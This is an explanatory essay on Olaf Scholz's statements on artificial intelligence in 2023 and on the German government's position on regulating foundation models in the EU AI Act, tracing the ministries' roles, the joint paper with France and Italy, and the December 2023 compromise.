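# Olaf Scholz's public positions on artificial intelligence in 2023

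## Who decided German AI policy in 2023, and what the sources can show

Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat (SPD), was chancellor of Germany from December 2021 to May 2025. Before that he had been mayor of Hamburg and then finance minister under Angela Merkel. Throughout 2023 he led a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours.

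In 2023, generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) became a matter for heads of government. The European Union was finishing its law on AI, the G7 began work on common rules through the Hiroshima AI Process, and Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Germany took part in all three, but Green and FDP ministers led the ministries responsible, not Scholz's Social Democrats. It is therefore unclear how much of German AI policy reflected Scholz's own views.

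### What a chancellor can decide

Article 65 of the German constitution states that the chancellor "shall determine and be responsible for the general guidelines of policy," in the English text printed by the bpb, the federal agency for civic education. But within those guidelines each minister runs a department independently, and the cabinet as a whole settles disputes between ministers.

*Richtlinienkompetenz des Bundeskanzlers* (2009), a short paper by the Bundestag's research service on the chancellor's guideline power, explains how these rules fit together. Guidelines are basic political decisions that bind ministers and need no particular form. On a question of great weight, the chancellor may also give a minister a direct instruction. A minister who thinks this goes too far could in principle go to the Constitutional Court, but the research service expected this to remain theoretical,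 since the chancellor can propose the minister's dismissal and the federal president has to comply.

The cabinet is the stronger limit on the chancellor. It decides by majority, and his vote counts for more than a minister's only in a tie, so his ministers can outvote him. He can keep a proposal off the cabinet's agenda, but he cannot use a guideline to undo a decision the cabinet has already made. Dismissing a minister from a coalition partner also risks his majority in parliament. When Scholz dismissed his FDP finance minister, Christian Lindner, in November 2024, the FDP left the government.

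Scholz did use the power openly on nuclear energy. The coalition parties disagreed about whether Germany's last three reactors should run past the end of 2022. On 17 October that year, Scholz decided that they could run until 15 April 2023, and the cabinet approved the necessary legal change two days later, according to World Nuclear News' *German cabinet approves extended reactor operations* (2022). He announced the decision in a letter to Lindner and to Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister. Zentner, in *Ausweg ohne Zugeständnis*, an editorial in parliament's newspaper, thought the letter fit for a history museum. The opposition Christian Democrats, in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Verlängerung der Laufzeit der Kernkraftwerke*, believed this was the first time he had invoked the power.

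So a guideline decision by Scholz could leave clear evidence, such as a dated letter to named ministers. But when the Christian Democrats asked in 2022 whether the ministries had an agreed position on the AI Act, the federal government replied that the coalition agreement was decisive and quoted the relevant passage (Bundesregierung, 2022).

In a five-line passage of the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021 2025*, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP backed the AI Act and a risk-based approach with several levels. They promised to protect digital civil rights, define liability rules and avoid "ex-ante" regulation that hinders innovation. Ex-ante regulation imposes duties that a developer must meet before a product reaches the market, and such duties were central to the AI Act. The qualifier about innovation allowed all three parties to sign, but left the ministries to argue later over which duties hinder innovation.

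### Who held which file

Scholz himself reallocated digital policy across the government in a decree of 8 December 2021, which also turned the transport and digital infrastructure ministry into a Ministry for Digital and Transport. Responsibility for computer games, for instance, moved to the economy ministry, as the Christian Democrats noted in a question that the Bundesregierung (2022) answered the following spring.

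Under the same decree, Habeck's economy ministry and the justice ministry, under Marco Buschmann of the FDP, jointly led on the AI Act until the end of the negotiations. The digital ministry, under Volker Wissing, also of the FDP, represented Germany in the council of EU telecommunications ministers, which handled the draft law. There it presented the position the ministries had agreed on.

The clearest account from 2023 is in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the published minutes of its digital committee. On 15 November Catarina dos Santos-Wintz (CDU/CSU) asked which ministry led in which international forum, and whether the ministries' priorities differed. Benjamin Brake, head of digital and data policy at the digital ministry, answered that the government presented a single position on AI regulation and divided the tasks clearly. He said the economy and justice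 ministries led on the AI Act, while his own ministry handled the G7 and G20. The chair welcomed guests from those three ministries to the debate on AI and named nobody from the chancellery.

Other ministries also helped shape the policy. Ana Dujić of the labour ministry, which the Social Democrat Hubertus Heil ran, told the same session that Germany's negotiating instructions had for months included a clause leaving member states room for their own employment law. The chancellor's party had a direct stake in this part of the text. The research ministry, the BMBF, published its own AI action plan that autumn. In the foreword, the FDP minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger wrote that regulation or bans alone would not help.

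The Christian Democratic opposition did not think the government spoke with one voice. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion from July 2023, called the split between ministries a symptom of discord among all three governing parties and blamed it for Germany's lack of weight in Brussels. The motion overstated the digital ministry's role by saying it was to conduct the actual negotiations. The government answer that the motion cites gives the ministry only the task of presenting the agreed position in the ministers' council. Both sides had an interest in their version. The government's own papers show that the coalition was slow to agree on some questions, but that falls well short of proving a quarrel.

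### The law and the models

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sets legal duties according to how risky a use of AI is. The Bundesregierung described the draft's risk tiers in its 2022 answer. The draft bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights may enter the European market only if they meet mandatory requirements, which a conformity assessment must first check. Systems with low or minimal risk face transparency duties in certain cases and few other requirements. Software that helps an employer choose between applicants is high-risk because of how the employer uses it.

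Foundation models fit badly into this scheme. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The same model can draft a birthday greeting or sort job applications, so its risk depends on what somebody builds on it. A law that regulates only uses puts the burden on the firm that builds the application, which may know little about how the model works. Regulating the model itself means imposing duties before anyone knows what it will be used for. The dispute of autumn 2023, and the joint paper that Germany wrote with France and Italy, were mainly about this choice.

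Even the vocabulary was unsettled. The Christian Democrats complained in their motion that the European Parliament's definitions of "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" were too hard to tell apart. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for roughly what most people in the 2023 debate called foundation models.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before chatbots became a political issue. Germany held a federal election that year, and the outgoing government submitted no position, leaving the matter to its successor. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Germany voted in favour but attached a statement on points it still wanted to improve. The German government later described the Council text, together with that statement, as the basis of its position in the subsequent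 negotiations (Bundesregierung, 2023).

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, only six days before the Council's decision. According to the Christian Democrats' motion, the Council had agreed to keep generative AI largely out of the Act for the moment and to ask the Commission for an impact assessment and a consultation first. The Parliament had half a year longer to react, and on 14 June 2023 it adopted a position that put rules for foundation models directly into the Act.

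The trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law, began straight afterwards. The participants aimed to finish by the end of the year. National governments take part only through the Council, whose presidency, held by Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for all the member states. The German ministries therefore had to agree at short notice on their reaction to each new compromise proposal, as the Bundesregierung told the German parliament in August.

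Germany came to these talks with strong research and few large models. The BMBF counted the country among the top five or six for AI publications and citations, but conceded that the United States dominated foundation models. Reinhard Brandl (CDU/CSU) told the digital committee that 73 percent of the models were in the United States, 15 percent came from China and only very few came from Europe. His group's motion takes the two percentages from a 2023 feasibility study by LEAM, an initiative for building large AI models in Europe. The motion also asks the government to support AI development through existing supercomputers or through LEAM. The figures count models and do not measure their quality or use. As German successes, the BMBF named Luminous, a model by the company Aleph Alpha, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The firm that released Stable Diffusion had its seat in London,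 which left Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, as the main German developer. Joana Cotar, a deputy without a party group, raised with the government a charge by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that Germany and France were undermining the talks on general-purpose AI to protect national champions, including Aleph Alpha. Anna Christmann, who answered for the economy ministry, did not mention the company but said that the government wanted the best conditions for those who develop AI models in Europe.

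### Three kinds of source

Because responsibility was so divided, it matters who is speaking in each document. The evidence on Scholz and AI consists of his own words, government papers and answers to parliament, and declarations from international meetings.

A remark by Scholz in a speech or interview shows his view, or at least the view he was willing to state in public, but not whether it affected policy. A chancellor's policy guidelines need no set form, so a speech could in principle lay one down, but showing that it did would require some sign that ministers treated it as binding. Ministers' remarks, in turn, don't establish the chancellor's view. When Wissing warned against a contest for the strictest regulation, he spoke as a minister with his own department and party to represent. Newspapers may well have reported such words as the position of "Berlin", which makes it easy to misattribute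 them to the chancellor.

A government paper shows a compromise between coalition parties. The economy ministry sent the answers on the AI Act to the Bundestag in the name of the whole government, so they show what the ministries could agree on and where they had not agreed. In August 2023, with the trilogue already under way, the Left party asked whether the government supported the European Parliament's plan to make providers of generative AI disclose their use of copyrighted training data. The government replied that it was still coordinating its position. On several other questions, it wrote that it was still examining the issue.

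The coalition's compromise on facial recognition shifted over time. In the coalition agreement, the three parties wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. By 2023 the government wanted to ban only real-time recognition, and it opposed an EU ban on analysing recordings later, for example as evidence in a criminal case. The Left asked how it justified this departure. The government denied departing from the agreement and cited another phrase in it, which rejects biometric recording for surveillance. This exchange shows what the coalition was prepared to defend, but not what Scholz would have preferred.

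A summit declaration shows what many states could accept, so it is the weakest evidence of any one leader's opinion. Twenty-eight countries sent ministers to Bletchley Park, and Habeck stood in for Scholz among the leaders. Daniela Kluckert, a state secretary in the digital ministry, told the Bundestag committee that the EU had collected the European positions and negotiated the text with the other countries, so Germany had not dealt with them directly. The officials' answers to that committee are better evidence than the declaration of what Germany itself had wanted.

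## What Scholz himself said about AI

Scholz spoke about AI several times in 2023, but rarely for more than a few sentences, and usually in talks on other subjects, such as economic growth, Franco-German relations or the United Nations. The government's press office summarised several of these appearances and mixed short quotations with paraphrase, so it isn't always clear which words were his.

### Before the summer

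Scholz's cabinet held two retreats in 2023 at Schloss Meseberg, the government's guest house in Brandenburg. The German Federal Government's account of the first, *There is every reason for optimism*, is undated, but Scholz said at the retreat that Germany wanted to be climate-neutral in 22 years. Since the target year is 2045, he was speaking in 2023.

Guests at the cabinet retreat briefed ministers on AI and other subjects. Scholz said afterwards that AI offered enormous opportunities for the energy sector, mobility and medical research. In each of these fields AI would help an existing industry do its work, and the account mentions no AI measure to go with them. His conclusion from the whole retreat, that "we must and wish to dare to make greater progress," echoed the title of the coalition agreement and could have applied to any item on the agenda. Lindner was more specific and thought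 that AI and the energy transition both needed a great deal of investment, above all from private sources.

AI was not yet part of Scholz's standard speech to industry. On 16 April he opened the Hannover Messe, a very large industrial trade fair. The German Federal Government's *Federal Chancellor opens the Hannover Messe* (2023) reports that he talked about climate neutrality, trade and skilled workers, and it does not mention AI.

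*Rede von Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz beim Tag der Industrie* (2023), the full text of Scholz's 19 June speech to the annual congress of the industry federation BDI, does not mention AI. Scholz set out a "transformation plan" in three chapters, on energy, the decarbonisation of industry and skilled labour. He did discuss semiconductors, where he thought Germany had slipped into one-sided dependence. He also cited the G7's Hiroshima summit for its line on China ("de-risking", not "de-coupling"), but did not mention the AI talks that had begun there. The European Parliament had voted on foundation models five days before the speech, and many of the companies in his audience would be subject to the AI Act.

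### Meseberg, 29 and 30 August

The cabinet spent part of the first day of its second Meseberg retreat on AI. It had invited Katharina Zweig, of the technical university in Kaiserslautern, and the founders of two AI companies, Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha and Christopher Kränzler of Lengoo. It then held a separate discussion of data protection and data use with Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna and Christian Klein, the head of the software company SAP.

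In the German Federal Government's *Impetus for growth in Germany*, Scholz said only that great changes were happening in AI. Lindner went further and spoke of an "industrial revolution". The National's *AI bosses called in to speed up German bureaucracy* (2023) quoted Scholz as expecting a "great transformation". He saw great potential in AI and wanted to make it usable for the country.

The newspaper's headline tied the invitation to Germany's slow administration. The link is plausible, since the retreat was also about cutting red tape, but the official account treats AI and red tape separately. The cabinet discussed red tape on the second day, and Lindner explained the government's plans for reducing it. In that account, Scholz does not say that AI would speed up the authorities' work.

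At the retreat, on 30 August, the cabinet approved a new national data strategy, "Progress through Data Use", which the digital, economy and interior ministries had written together. It included changes to the law that were to run until the end of 2024 (Rödl & Partner, *New government data strategy*, 2023). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted National Data Strategy (Nationale Datenstrategie)*, the strategy aimed to make data easier to combine across systems and to encourage its responsible use. The strategy mattered for AI because developers train models on data, which German companies and researchers often struggled to get. On the day the retreat opened, the digital industry association Bitkom (2023) had argued that billions in AI funding would achieve nothing if the state went on withholding the data that AI needs.

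Scholz closed the retreat by saying that "Germany needs a fast pace." Almost halfway through its term, however, the government had completed only about a tenth of its 334 digital projects, according to the association Bitkom.

### The United Nations, 19 September

Three weeks later Scholz addressed the UN General Assembly in New York. The speech was mostly about the war in Ukraine, climate change and a fairer world order. Only four sentences were about AI, but they are his clearest statement of the year on the technology's risks.

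In the official English text of his UN speech, *Speech by Federal Chancellor Olaf Scholz at the 78th General Debate* (2023), Scholz argued that the UN had to face the problems of the future. He said one of the major issues was how all of humanity could make use of technological progress. He said AI offered "tremendous opportunities" but warned that it could "cement the division of the world" if only a few people benefited, if algorithms took account of only part of reality, or if richer countries kept access to themselves. For this reason, he said, Germany was promoting discussion of the Global Digital Compact, a set of common principles for digital technology that the UN's members were then preparing. He added that states should also discuss common rules for the possible use of generative AI as a weapon.

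The German text, *Rede des Bundeskanzlers der Bundesrepublik Deutschland Olaf Scholz, MdB* (2023), differs slightly from the English version. In it, the opportunities are merely "große" (great), and the sentence about weapons begins with "Dabei", meaning roughly "in the course of this". That word ties the weapons rules to the talks on the Compact, a link missing from the English version. The German text also includes alternative greetings for a man or a woman in the chair, which shows that it is a script and that the AI passage was prepared in advance.

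It is less clear what Scholz meant by generative AI as a weapon, and he gave no example. He may have been thinking of propaganda or cyberattacks as much as battlefield uses. He proposed a conversation about rules but did not suggest any.

His other worries were about fairness between rich and poor countries. They fitted his call in the same speech for more African, Asian and Latin American influence in the Security Council, and set him apart from some of the other speakers that week. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of transcripts from 19 to 26 September on the web forum LessWrong, shows that some leaders addressed existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Attitudes ranged from Israel's and Britain's calls for serious global action to Malta's outright dismissal. Existential risk was therefore already a respectable subject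 for a head of government at the UN, but Scholz called climate change the "greatest challenge of all".

### Hamburg and Heilbronn

On 9 and 10 October, the German and French cabinets met in Hamburg for their first joint retreat. Scholz began his press conference with French President Emmanuel Macron by discussing Hamas's attack on Israel two days before the retreat. He later discussed AI as part of European technological sovereignty, by which he broadly meant Europe's ability to develop and run important technology without depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

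According to the German Federal Government's *Discussing global policy and the major issues of tomorrow*, Scholz said the two governments both wanted to make the most of technological progress. They had looked at what AI could do and at the skills European companies and universities already had. "More can be done," he said, adding that he wanted to speed up the partnership. He named no joint project, budget or date.

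On the first day of the Hamburg meeting, Bitkom (2023) expected Scholz and Macron to discuss the AI Act, and urged France and Germany to make sure that the law did not stifle AI with rigid rules. The Act does not appear in the official account of what Scholz told the press. He did complain about regulation in general, saying that the EU had to move faster and clear out its "jungle of sub-sections and bureaucracy". A listener could easily have applied this to the AI Act, but Scholz did not do so himself. About six weeks after the meeting, the two governments and Italy were backing the joint paper on foundation models. France and Germany may well have laid the groundwork for it in Hamburg, but nothing in Scholz's reported remarks confirms this.

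Scholz spoke most warmly about AI on 12 November in Heilbronn, in south-west Germany. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, named after the founder of the retail group behind Lidl, had invited him to see its plans for the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai). GTAI's *Heilbronn Seeks to Become Europe's Biggest AI Ecosystem* (2023) described a 30-hectare site with laboratories, a data centre and a start-up centre, at a cost in the hundreds of millions. Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, was again among the guests, so Scholz had now met him at two AI events in eleven weeks.

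The fullest account of the visit is SCHUNK's *The future is open, and it will be a good one!* (2023). SCHUNK makes gripping and automation technology and has been a partner of Ipai from the start, so it had good reason to emphasize praise. Scholz told his hosts that Germany did not have to import AI from other countries. He said it had the best chance to "keep up with the global competition with our own skills", and that this would strengthen its technological sovereignty. He was also impressed that private money had started the project. The guests also discussed regulation and governance, but SCHUNK quoted nothing from Scholz on either.

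"Keep up" was a more modest ambition than he had expressed before ChatGPT. After visiting the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Kaiserslautern, he called Germany "one of the countries at the forefront" of AI science and expertise, according to an undated DFKI press release. The machine learning professor Sebastian Vollmer, who was there, dated the visit to 18 March 2022 in *A visit from German Chancellor Olaf Scholz*. Scholz was a guest in both Kaiserslautern and Heilbronn, and guests tend to flatter their hosts, so the change of tone is only weak evidence that he had become more worried about Germany's position.

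### The digital summit in Jena

The government held its annual digital summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November. The economy and digital ministries organised it, and more than 1,000 experts from the digital sector attended, according to the economy ministry (BMWK). AI was one of the main subjects. The summit's German motto, printed on de.digital's *Programm Digital-Gipfel 2023* (2023), placed the digital transformation "in der Zeitenwende". Scholz had made the word "Zeitenwende", meaning a historic turning point, famous after Russia invaded Ukraine.

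Scholz joined a panel discussion on the second afternoon. "We need to accelerate our efforts," he said, and added that things were moving forward, according to DW's *3 ways Germany wants to claim tech leadership* (2023). DW's reporter placed these remarks in the context of the international race in AI and quantum computing, but the words quoted from Scholz mention neither.

Scholz praised the new immigration law for skilled workers, which lowered the barriers for people from outside the EU, as "the most modern immigration law in the world". The shortage of skilled workers was a concern for AI companies. Bitkom had put the shortage of IT experts in Germany at around 137,000 at the end of 2022, and Nicole Büttner, who ran the Berlin AI company Merantix Momentum, told DW that it was hurting start-ups and medium-sized firms. But the law was not specific to AI. Scholz had promised the same "most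 modern" law to industry in June, in the speech that did not mention AI, and had presented it as an answer to the retirement of the baby boomers.

The German news agency dpa reported the same panel as a story about computer chips. A few days earlier, the Constitutional Court had ruled that the government could not shift 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into its climate fund. The ruling cast doubt on about ten billion euros of subsidies for a factory that the American company Intel planned in Magdeburg. In the report, which the news site Aussiedlerbote published as *Federal Chancellor "confident" about chip factory subsidy*, Scholz was optimistic about the money but would not guarantee it.

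Neither DW nor dpa quoted Scholz on AI regulation, which is odd because people at the summit were debating it. The joint paper with France and Italy had become public on the summit's first day, as dpa reported in Aussiedlerbote's *Digital summit* (2023). *Controversy at digital summit on AI*, another dpa story in Aussiedlerbote, reports that Habeck and Wissing opposed restrictions on the basic technology, while Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought industry self-regulation was too weak. The story does not mention Scholz. A defence of the new paper by the chancellor would have been newsworthy, so he probably said little or nothing about it, though news reports are less complete than a transcript.

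### What he returned to and what he left out

Scholz's most constant theme was the need for Germany to move faster. He called for this at both Meseberg retreats and also in Hamburg and Jena, though he was usually talking about the whole economy. He raised technological sovereignty only in the autumn, in Hamburg and Heilbronn, where he connected it directly with AI. Skilled workers were a concern of his all year, whether or not he was discussing AI. Members of his government often said that AI would make companies more productive or the administration more efficient, but this claim is much harder to find in his own statements. At Jena, the economy ministry, rather than Scholz, promoted AI as a way to raise productivity and ease the labour shortage.

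Outside the G7, none of these remarks deals with catastrophic risk, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps somebody build a biological weapon. His sentence at the UN about weapons came closest. He also did not say whether the law should place duties on the developers of foundation models. He did not explicitly mention deepfakes or disinformation, though he may have had them in mind in New York. Nor did he raise the fear that AI would destroy jobs, which one might have expected from a Social Democrat. His silence does not prove that he was indifferent. Green and FDP ministers were handling the AI Act, so he also had a political reason to leave the details to them.

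Scholz spoke more about AI in 2024, but still mainly as a matter of economic strength. On 26 January he met his Future Council, a group of advisers from business, science and society, to discuss generative AI. They agreed that Germany had to catch up with the leading countries and needed more computing capacity, according to acatech's *Future Council of the Federal Chancellor* (2024). In April he opened the Hannover Messe again and praised its focus on AI, as Bernama reported from dpa. On 2 June he told an economic forum in Bad Saarow that the "exponentially increasing capacities of artificial intelligence" would make the economy change faster, a stronger claim about the technology than any he had made in these 2023 appearances. heise online's *Olaf Scholz* (2024) also has him quoting a poem by Erich Kästner about a car that nobody can steer. He was describing people's unease at rapid change,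 which he thought extremists were exploiting, rather than warning of a loss of control over AI. At the next digital summit, in Frankfurt that October, he opened his *Rede von Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz beim Digital-Gipfel* (2024) by saying that digitalisation was central to every economic development, every security question and every global challenge, though he admitted this was hardly a revolutionary observation for that audience.

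## The government's written position on foundation models in the EU AI Act

Scholz said so little about rules for foundation models that this section relies on the ministries' papers for the German position. The first was a short statement that did not mention such models. A year later, Germany was backing a proposal that brought the trilogue close to failure.

### From the Council vote to the digital committee

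The Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022), a note dated 25 November, does not list the improvements Germany wanted. The government instead referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November.

By August 2023 the government had partly settled its position. When the Left party asked whether foundation models should count as high-risk, the government replied that it did not think so at present, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose and a foundation model has no specific purpose. It also rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI, but was still considering special requirements for generative systems. These had to be proportionate and workable for every firm between the model's developer and the final user, and they should not lead European developers to hold back.

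The same set of answers includes an example of regulation by use. The Left asked whether a school that used ChatGPT in lessons could have the legal duties of a provider. The government said this depended on how the school used it. If the use fell under one of the educational purposes on the high-risk list, the school or the body running it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

In the trilogue, the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency favoured a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Davies (2023) writes in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that the negotiators seemed to have reached a consensus by the end of October. But on 9 November, opposition to any regulation of foundation models arose in a Council working group, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing,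 in *AI Act at risk* (2023), blamed a "sudden U-turn" by Germany, France and Italy in particular.

Six days later Reinhard Brandl (CDU/CSU) asked the economy ministry's Anna Christmann about press reports that Germany had joined France in resisting stricter rules. She told the Bundestag committee that the government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. In her view, developers should face rules on transparency and some general information, while the core of the Act should deal with uses. She added that the Parliament had made proposals in the same direction.

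"U-turn" is only half right for Germany. The ministries had already argued in August that risk depends on purpose, and the government's position changed in November only on how binding developers' duties should be. Three days before the joint paper appeared, Christmann still spoke of regulation and "Transparenzvorschriften" (transparency rules), but the paper relied on codes of conduct.

### The joint paper with France and Italy

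On 18 November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, or informal position paper, meant for the Spanish presidency. They welcomed the law as a whole but insisted that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They therefore wanted to separate models from the general-purpose AI systems built on them, and thought that regulating the systems fitted the Act's risk-based approach better. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) gave the example that the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

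The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the foundation models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could build on the principles that the G7 was developing in the Hiroshima process and on Article 69 of the draft Act. Article 69 covered voluntary codes, however, so it fit poorly with a mandatory scheme.

The mandatory element was the model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. The card would describe how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments gave examples from current industry practice, such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Since the cards were to follow "best practices within the developers community",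 the industry would largely have set its own standard.

An AI governance body could help write guidelines and could check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body should make suspected violations public. The governments wrote only that the body "could" check the model cards, so they did not commit to regular inspections.

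Developers would face no sanctions at first. The governments would consider sanctions only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem. An analysis and an impact assessment would also have to come first.

The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach for foundation models", even though extra duties for the biggest models would mostly have affected American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier idea was to bind only the major providers to the code. The three governments feared that customers would then trust the smaller European providers less.

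It is not entirely clear how binding the code would have been. The Decoder described voluntary rules that would bind the companies that signed up, but the paper required a model card from every developer. Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. His question was fair, but he overstated his case when he wrote that there would be no external check.

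### What a developer and its customer would have owed

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and a software firm uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. Suppose also that, because of its training data, the model tends to give lower scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers.

Under the joint paper, the developer would have had to provide a model card. If the developer had studied bias properly, the card would have included the results, which might have alerted the software firm. If not, the governance body could have objected, but nobody could have fined the developer at first. The remaining duties would have fallen to the software firm. Because ranking applicants is a high-risk use, the firm would have had to meet the Act's mandatory requirements and complete a conformity assessment before selling its program. To find the bias, it would have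 had to test the model from outside or rely on the card.

Under the Parliament's text, the software firm would have had much the same duties, but the developer would have had considerably more. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) set out the main ones in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, an article in *Le Monde* with eleven other signatories. Developers would have to follow rules on transparency and on preventing and reducing risks, and give other firms full and intelligible documentation. Independent experts would have to test the models before release and regularly afterwards. In the example, the developer should have looked for the bias, reduced it and told the software firm what remained.

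Such work costs money, and the expense would burden a small European developer more than OpenAI. But many firms may build on the same model, and it is wasteful for each to search for a fault the developer could have found once.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, rejected the governments' proposal. But in a post quoted by Meyer, he argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was just what the Parliament was asking for. An unnamed parliament official called the proposal "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

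### The arguments for and against

Habeck defended Germany's position at the digital summit in Jena. DW reported that he wanted the EU to regulate specific applications rather than the technology itself. In a podcast recorded at the summit, he warned that overregulation would give Europe "the best traffic regulations, but no traffic on the road" (Aussiedlerbote). His argument was more about industry than safety. Europe had few large models, and he feared that strict rules would keep it that way.

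His colleagues made similar points to Reuters, whose report Inquirer Technology carried as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Wissing thought Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete with the best in AI. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economy ministry, said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area where both the technology and the law were still unsettled.

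German business had been pressing for something similar. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November, the day before the joint paper circulated, that the industry federation BDI and its French counterpart MEDEF had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation. Bitkom announced its support for the paper on 23 November. Bitkom president Ralf Wintergerst argued in the association's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that tiers would tie a developer's duties to the size of its model, and that size does not measure risk. He added that a developer cannot foresee everything other firms will do with its model, let alone prevent all the harm.

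Both of Wintergerst's points have some force. A small model used in a hospital can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But the firm that builds the hospital application also has limited information, because it usually has no access to the training data and did not run the original tests. Bengio and his co-signatories made this the centre of their case. They wrote that foundation models are unreliable, that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work, and that putting nearly the whole regulatory burden on the firms that use them would be unfair and would harm European industry. They also suggested that complying with a European law would help European developers compete by serving as a label of trust.

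Bengio's more personal charge, that Germany and France were undermining the talks to protect national champions, had already come up in the digital committee. Christmann promised good conditions for European developers and replied that Germany was trying to move the negotiations forward and wanted them finished as soon as possible, so that companies had reliable rules. That was the government's position, she said, "und keine andere" (and no other). Her reply dealt with the accusation of sabotage but did little to answer the one of favouritism, because good conditions for European developers were what Bengio thought Germany was after.

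Circumstantial evidence supports his suspicion. Meyer called the German government "an enthusiastic champion" of Aleph Alpha, which had received money from SAP and Bosch. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral had stepped up the pressure on their governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to Macron, handled Mistral's lobbying. Still, the German ministries had set out their argument about purposes by August, and their proposal would have spared OpenAI and Google as well as Aleph Alpha. Company interests and a genuine view of how the law should work both favoured the same position, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

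Opposition grew in the last days of November. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure", according to Bareis. The conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also objected to taking foundation models out of the Act and leaving them to self-regulation. It argued that the resulting legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) of 30 November. The objection carried some weight because the three governments had themselves called legal certainty "of utmost importance". The campaign group Control AI published a YouGov poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents in four EU countries supported regulating foundation models. However, the group had a stake in the result, and few respondents probably had a firm view on details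 such as model cards.

The German AI Association (2023) represented more than 400 companies, some of which develop foundation models while many more build on them. In its statement of 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications. It rejected tiers based on the amount of computation used in training and opposed copyright rules that went beyond existing law. But it was also worried about the firms that build on the models, many of them small. The association argued that without sufficient documentation from the developer, these firms face costs and a liability risk that they cannot manage. They might then avoid the technology altogether, or buy only from developers rich enough to cover their customers' legal risks, which would strengthen the biggest companies.

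The German AI industry's association therefore wanted "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a clearly defined set of developers. It supported the spirit of the European Commission's compromise proposal, which required developers to inform the firms using their models. On this point, the association wanted firmer duties than the German government did.

### The December compromise and Germany's assent

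The Commission's proposal had dropped the term "foundation models". According to Meyer, it required makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Another technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and negotiators reached a political agreement late on 8 December.

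The agreement placed legal duties on model providers. All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Some exemptions apply to open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

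The Act went against Germany's main principle by regulating models as well as applications, in two tiers. It also includes sanctions, which Germany had opposed. But it adopted stronger versions of several German proposals. It requires documentation similar to a model card, and the Commission's new AI Office took the place of the proposed governance body. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The computing threshold for the stricter tier was also high enough to exclude the models then offered by Aleph Alpha, the company that critics thought Germany was protecting.

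The German government took until the end of January 2024 to decide whether to accept the result, mainly because of hesitation in Wissing's digital ministry. When coalition partners cannot agree on an EU law, Germany usually abstains in the Council, and under qualified majority rules an abstention works like a vote against. France also had doubts. Four member states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law, so Germany, France, Italy and any fourth country could have stopped the Act. On 30 January the coalition agreed to support it, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

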